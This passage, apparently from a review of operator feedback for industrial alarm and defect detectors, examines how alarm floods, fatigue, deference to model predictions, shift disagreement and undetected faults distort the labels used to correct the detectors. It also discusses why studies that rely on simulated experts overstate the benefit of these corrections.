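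At 26 seconds each, an operator can handle 23 alarms in ten minutes, so seven of the 30 have to wait. If labeling each alarm takes another ten seconds, the operator can handle only 16. Real emergencies can be much busier. Chemical Processing's *Plant Assesses Alarm Displays* describes tests with simulated alarm floods that averaged 110 alarms per ten minutes, or one every five and a half seconds. Nobody can label alarms carefully at that speed. A correction method such as DAICS, which needed an intervention every nine minutes on a small testbed, adds to the operator's work even when there are few alarms.

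Filtering out unimportant alarms may help less than expected. Stanton, in *Sorting the Wheat from the Chaff*, varied both the share of alarms that mattered, from 2% to 10%, and how fast alarms appeared, from one every second to one every eight seconds. The share had no effect on how well people detected the important alarms, but the speed did. Screen layout can matter too. *Empirically evaluating and developing alarm rate standards* found a significant difference between listing alarms by time and grouping them by category when 20 alarms appeared in ten minutes.

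Fatigue also builds up over days. Hand (2012), in *The Keys to Operator Performance*, reports that operators perform steadily for eight consecutive working days but make twice as many errors on the ninth. That figure comes from a trade magazine and does not concern labelling. If both error rates in the earlier example doubled, however, operators would confirm 60% of real alarms and dismiss 90% of false ones. They would then label 20 of the 50 real faults "normal" instead of 10, and 76% of the "fault" labels would be wrong.

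The simplest remedy is to label alarms after responding to them. Stanton notes that process operators rarely have to acknowledge alarms in real time, and the same is surely true of labelling them. An operator could label an alarm in a quiet hour or leave the labelling to a process engineer the next day. People forget what they saw, so a short note at the time of the alarm would help.

A plant could also record the conditions in which someone gave a label. In *Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025), 92 people, mostly chemical engineering students, handled failures on a simulated formaldehyde plant. The simulator's logs provided measures such as reaction time and the number of alarms each person silenced, and some of these helped predict whether the person would respond correctly. If such measures also help predict whether a label is correct, a plant could send labels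 given during a rushed half hour for another review.

### Deference to the model

An operator who sees the model's prediction first may simply agree with it. If the prediction is wrong, the label repeats the mistake, and the next round of training reinforces it.

*Correcting User Decisions Based on Incorrect Machine Learning Decisions* (2024) measured how students changed their answers after seeing those of models that were right in 66.7%, 75% or 80% of cases. Students who were about as accurate as the model improved, for example from 75.4% to 83.5% with the 75% model. Those who were much less accurate also improved, but did not surpass the model's accuracy. Students who were much more accurate than the model did worse after seeing its answers.

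The last result partly follows from how the study grouped the students. A student who starts with every answer right can only do worse by changing one. The result still matters for a plant, because the experts most able to correct a model are those who know more than it does. They would do better to record their judgement before they see the model's score. This is easy for a photograph of a part, but harder for an alarm, because the alarm already reveals the model's output. One solution is to mix some randomly chosen normal periods into the review list, without showing which periods in the list raised alarms.

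### Disagreement between shifts

Suppose the day shift accepts pump vibration up to 6 mm/s, while the night shift reports anything above 5. Readings between 5 and 6 then get contradictory labels, and the model's alarm limit will depend on which shift labels more cases. If outdoor temperature is among the inputs, the model may also learn that cold air indicates a fault, because the stricter shift works at night.

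Overall agreement can hide such differences. In the 1,000-alarm example, two independent operators with the same error rates would give the same label to 89% of alarms. But they would agree on only 34, or about a quarter, of the 141 alarms that at least one of them called a fault. Plants should therefore measure agreement on faults separately.

Szklarzewski and colleagues describe how inspectors at Los Alamos National Laboratory used to look at each image in a standalone viewer and enter their decision in a spreadsheet. This process did not record where a defect was or why the inspector rejected the part, which made it hard to compare inspectors. The laboratory's new software highlights suspicious areas, lets the inspector accept, reject or redraw them, and stores the result. It can also compare a trainee's decisions with cases that experts have reviewed.

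Some disagreement will remain. The same paper notes that experts may agree that a defect is present and where it is, but draw its boundary differently. This often doesn't matter for accepting or rejecting a part. If it does, for instance because the specification limits the area of a scratch, the quality engineers have to agree on a written definition of the boundary before anyone labels more images.

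### Missed faults

Operators mostly give feedback on alarms, so they rarely correct the model when it misses a fault. Suppose the equipment in the earlier example had 70 faults, of which 50 caused alarms and 20 did not. The detector's recall is 50/70, or 71%, but nobody can calculate this from the operators' labels because they don't include the 20 missed faults.

Learning from the labels can then make the detector miss more faults even as it seems to improve. Suppose it stops raising alarms like those the operators dismissed, and the same events happen again the following year. It now raises 87 alarms, 40 of them real. Precision has risen from 5% to 46%, but recall has fallen from 71% to 57%, because the detector no longer raises alarms for faults like the ten that the operators wrongly dismissed. Without those alarms, nobody gets another chance to label these faults correctly.

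A researcher whom Yang and colleagues interviewed described the same asymmetry in rules for text, saying that false alarms were relatively easy to fix but misses were much harder because people "don't necessarily know what to look for". Even when someone does report a miss, the model may be unable to use the report. In the memory-bank experiments, reports of missed defects brought no improvement. Abbas and colleagues give an extreme example, a cable whose wires are in the wrong order. Each small patch of the image looks exactly like a patch of a good cable, so no change to the stored patches can reveal the defect.

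A plant can estimate how many faults its detector misses by using a source that does not depend on alarms, such as routine inspections. Suppose inspections find 28 faults, of which 20 had also caused alarms. The detector's recall is then about 20/28, or 71%. If it detected 50 faults, the total is about 50 × 28/20 = 70, so it missed about 20. This estimate assumes that inspectors are equally likely to find faults with and without alarms. If they start with the equipment that raised alarms, the recall estimate will be too high. Labelling a small random share of the records that caused no alarm, as Vishwakarma and colleagues propose, avoids this problem but takes a long time when faults are rare.

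### Simulated and real experts

Much of the evidence for correction methods comes from programs that stand in for experts. The table lists some of the main tests.

| Study | Who gave the feedback | Data | What the study measured |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Abdelaty and colleagues (DAICS) | Presumably the dataset's own labels | Recordings from two water testbeds | False alarms, F1 |
| Abbas and colleagues | A program with the correct labels | Public inspection photographs | AUROC on held-out images |
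| Alkan and colleagues (FROTE) | Randomly altered rules | Public datasets | Agreement with the rules, F1 |
| Gramelt and colleagues | A simulated inspector | Photographs of castings and welds | Accuracy |
| Kraus and colleagues | One expert | Recordings from a metal press | Accuracy |
| Nikitin and Kaski | Maintenance experts | Office computers | Precision, recall, F1 |
| Dix and colleagues | Five power plant operators | Recordings from their plant | Ratings of explanations |
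| Das and colleagues | Machine operators at work | A working factory | Share of alarms that operators acted on |
| Szklarzewski and colleagues | Inspectors trying out new software | Metal parts | Nothing yet about the inspectors' speed or consistency |

Most studies that precisely measured the benefit of a correction used simulated experts. Those with plant staff measured other things, such as whether operators liked an explanation. The metal press study comes closest to combining precise measurement with plant staff, but only one expert marked the force curves, and the researchers had arranged the press speeds to create a false rule.

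Simulation makes a method look better than it is, mainly because the simulated expert is always right. In the 1,000-alarm example, it would correctly label 50 alarms "fault" and 950 "normal". It also never gets tired or defers to the model. In some tests, it drew its rules from data that a real expert would not have had. Abbas and colleagues say that their results are an upper limit and that a live trial must come before any industrial claims.

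Small benchmarks also add uncertainty. For toothbrushes, Abbas and colleagues had only about 13 held-out images in each split, and the change in AUROC ranged from −0.03 to +0.31 depending on how they divided the images. A plant that tests a correction on one small set of parts could get either result by chance.

A few studies have compared simulated users with real ones, though not in plants. *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning* (2024) used simulated users to predict which kinds of explanation would help people do a task. Of 17 differences found in simulation, 7 also appeared with real people. None reversed, and the real users showed no effects that the simulation had missed. The simulation matched the better-performing users most closely. These results suggest using simulation to rule out methods, since one that fails with a simulated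 expert will probably fail with operators too. Success in simulation is much weaker evidence that a method will work with operators.

*A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations* (2023) found that simulated analysts' individual decisions were only modestly associated with those of human analysts. According to the paper, larger differences are likely where outside knowledge is especially important and people lack the time to examine every piece of information. Control rooms often meet both conditions. Outside knowledge can also give real experts an advantage, because an operator may know about a bypass that no simulated user could infer from the data.

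Moving from a simple test to a realistic one can affect results as much as moving from simulated to real users. *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes a way of teaching software agents that all kinds of users found easy and effective in a simple grid world, but that was ineffective even for experts in a more complex video game.

Researchers who can't recruit operators could still make their simulations more realistic. Wu and colleagues built one of their simulated users from measurements of how real people made decisions. Researchers testing an industrial correction method could likewise base simulated operators on the measured error rates of real ones. They should also concentrate the errors on particular kinds of fault, because an operator who overlooks one slow leak will probably overlook the next.
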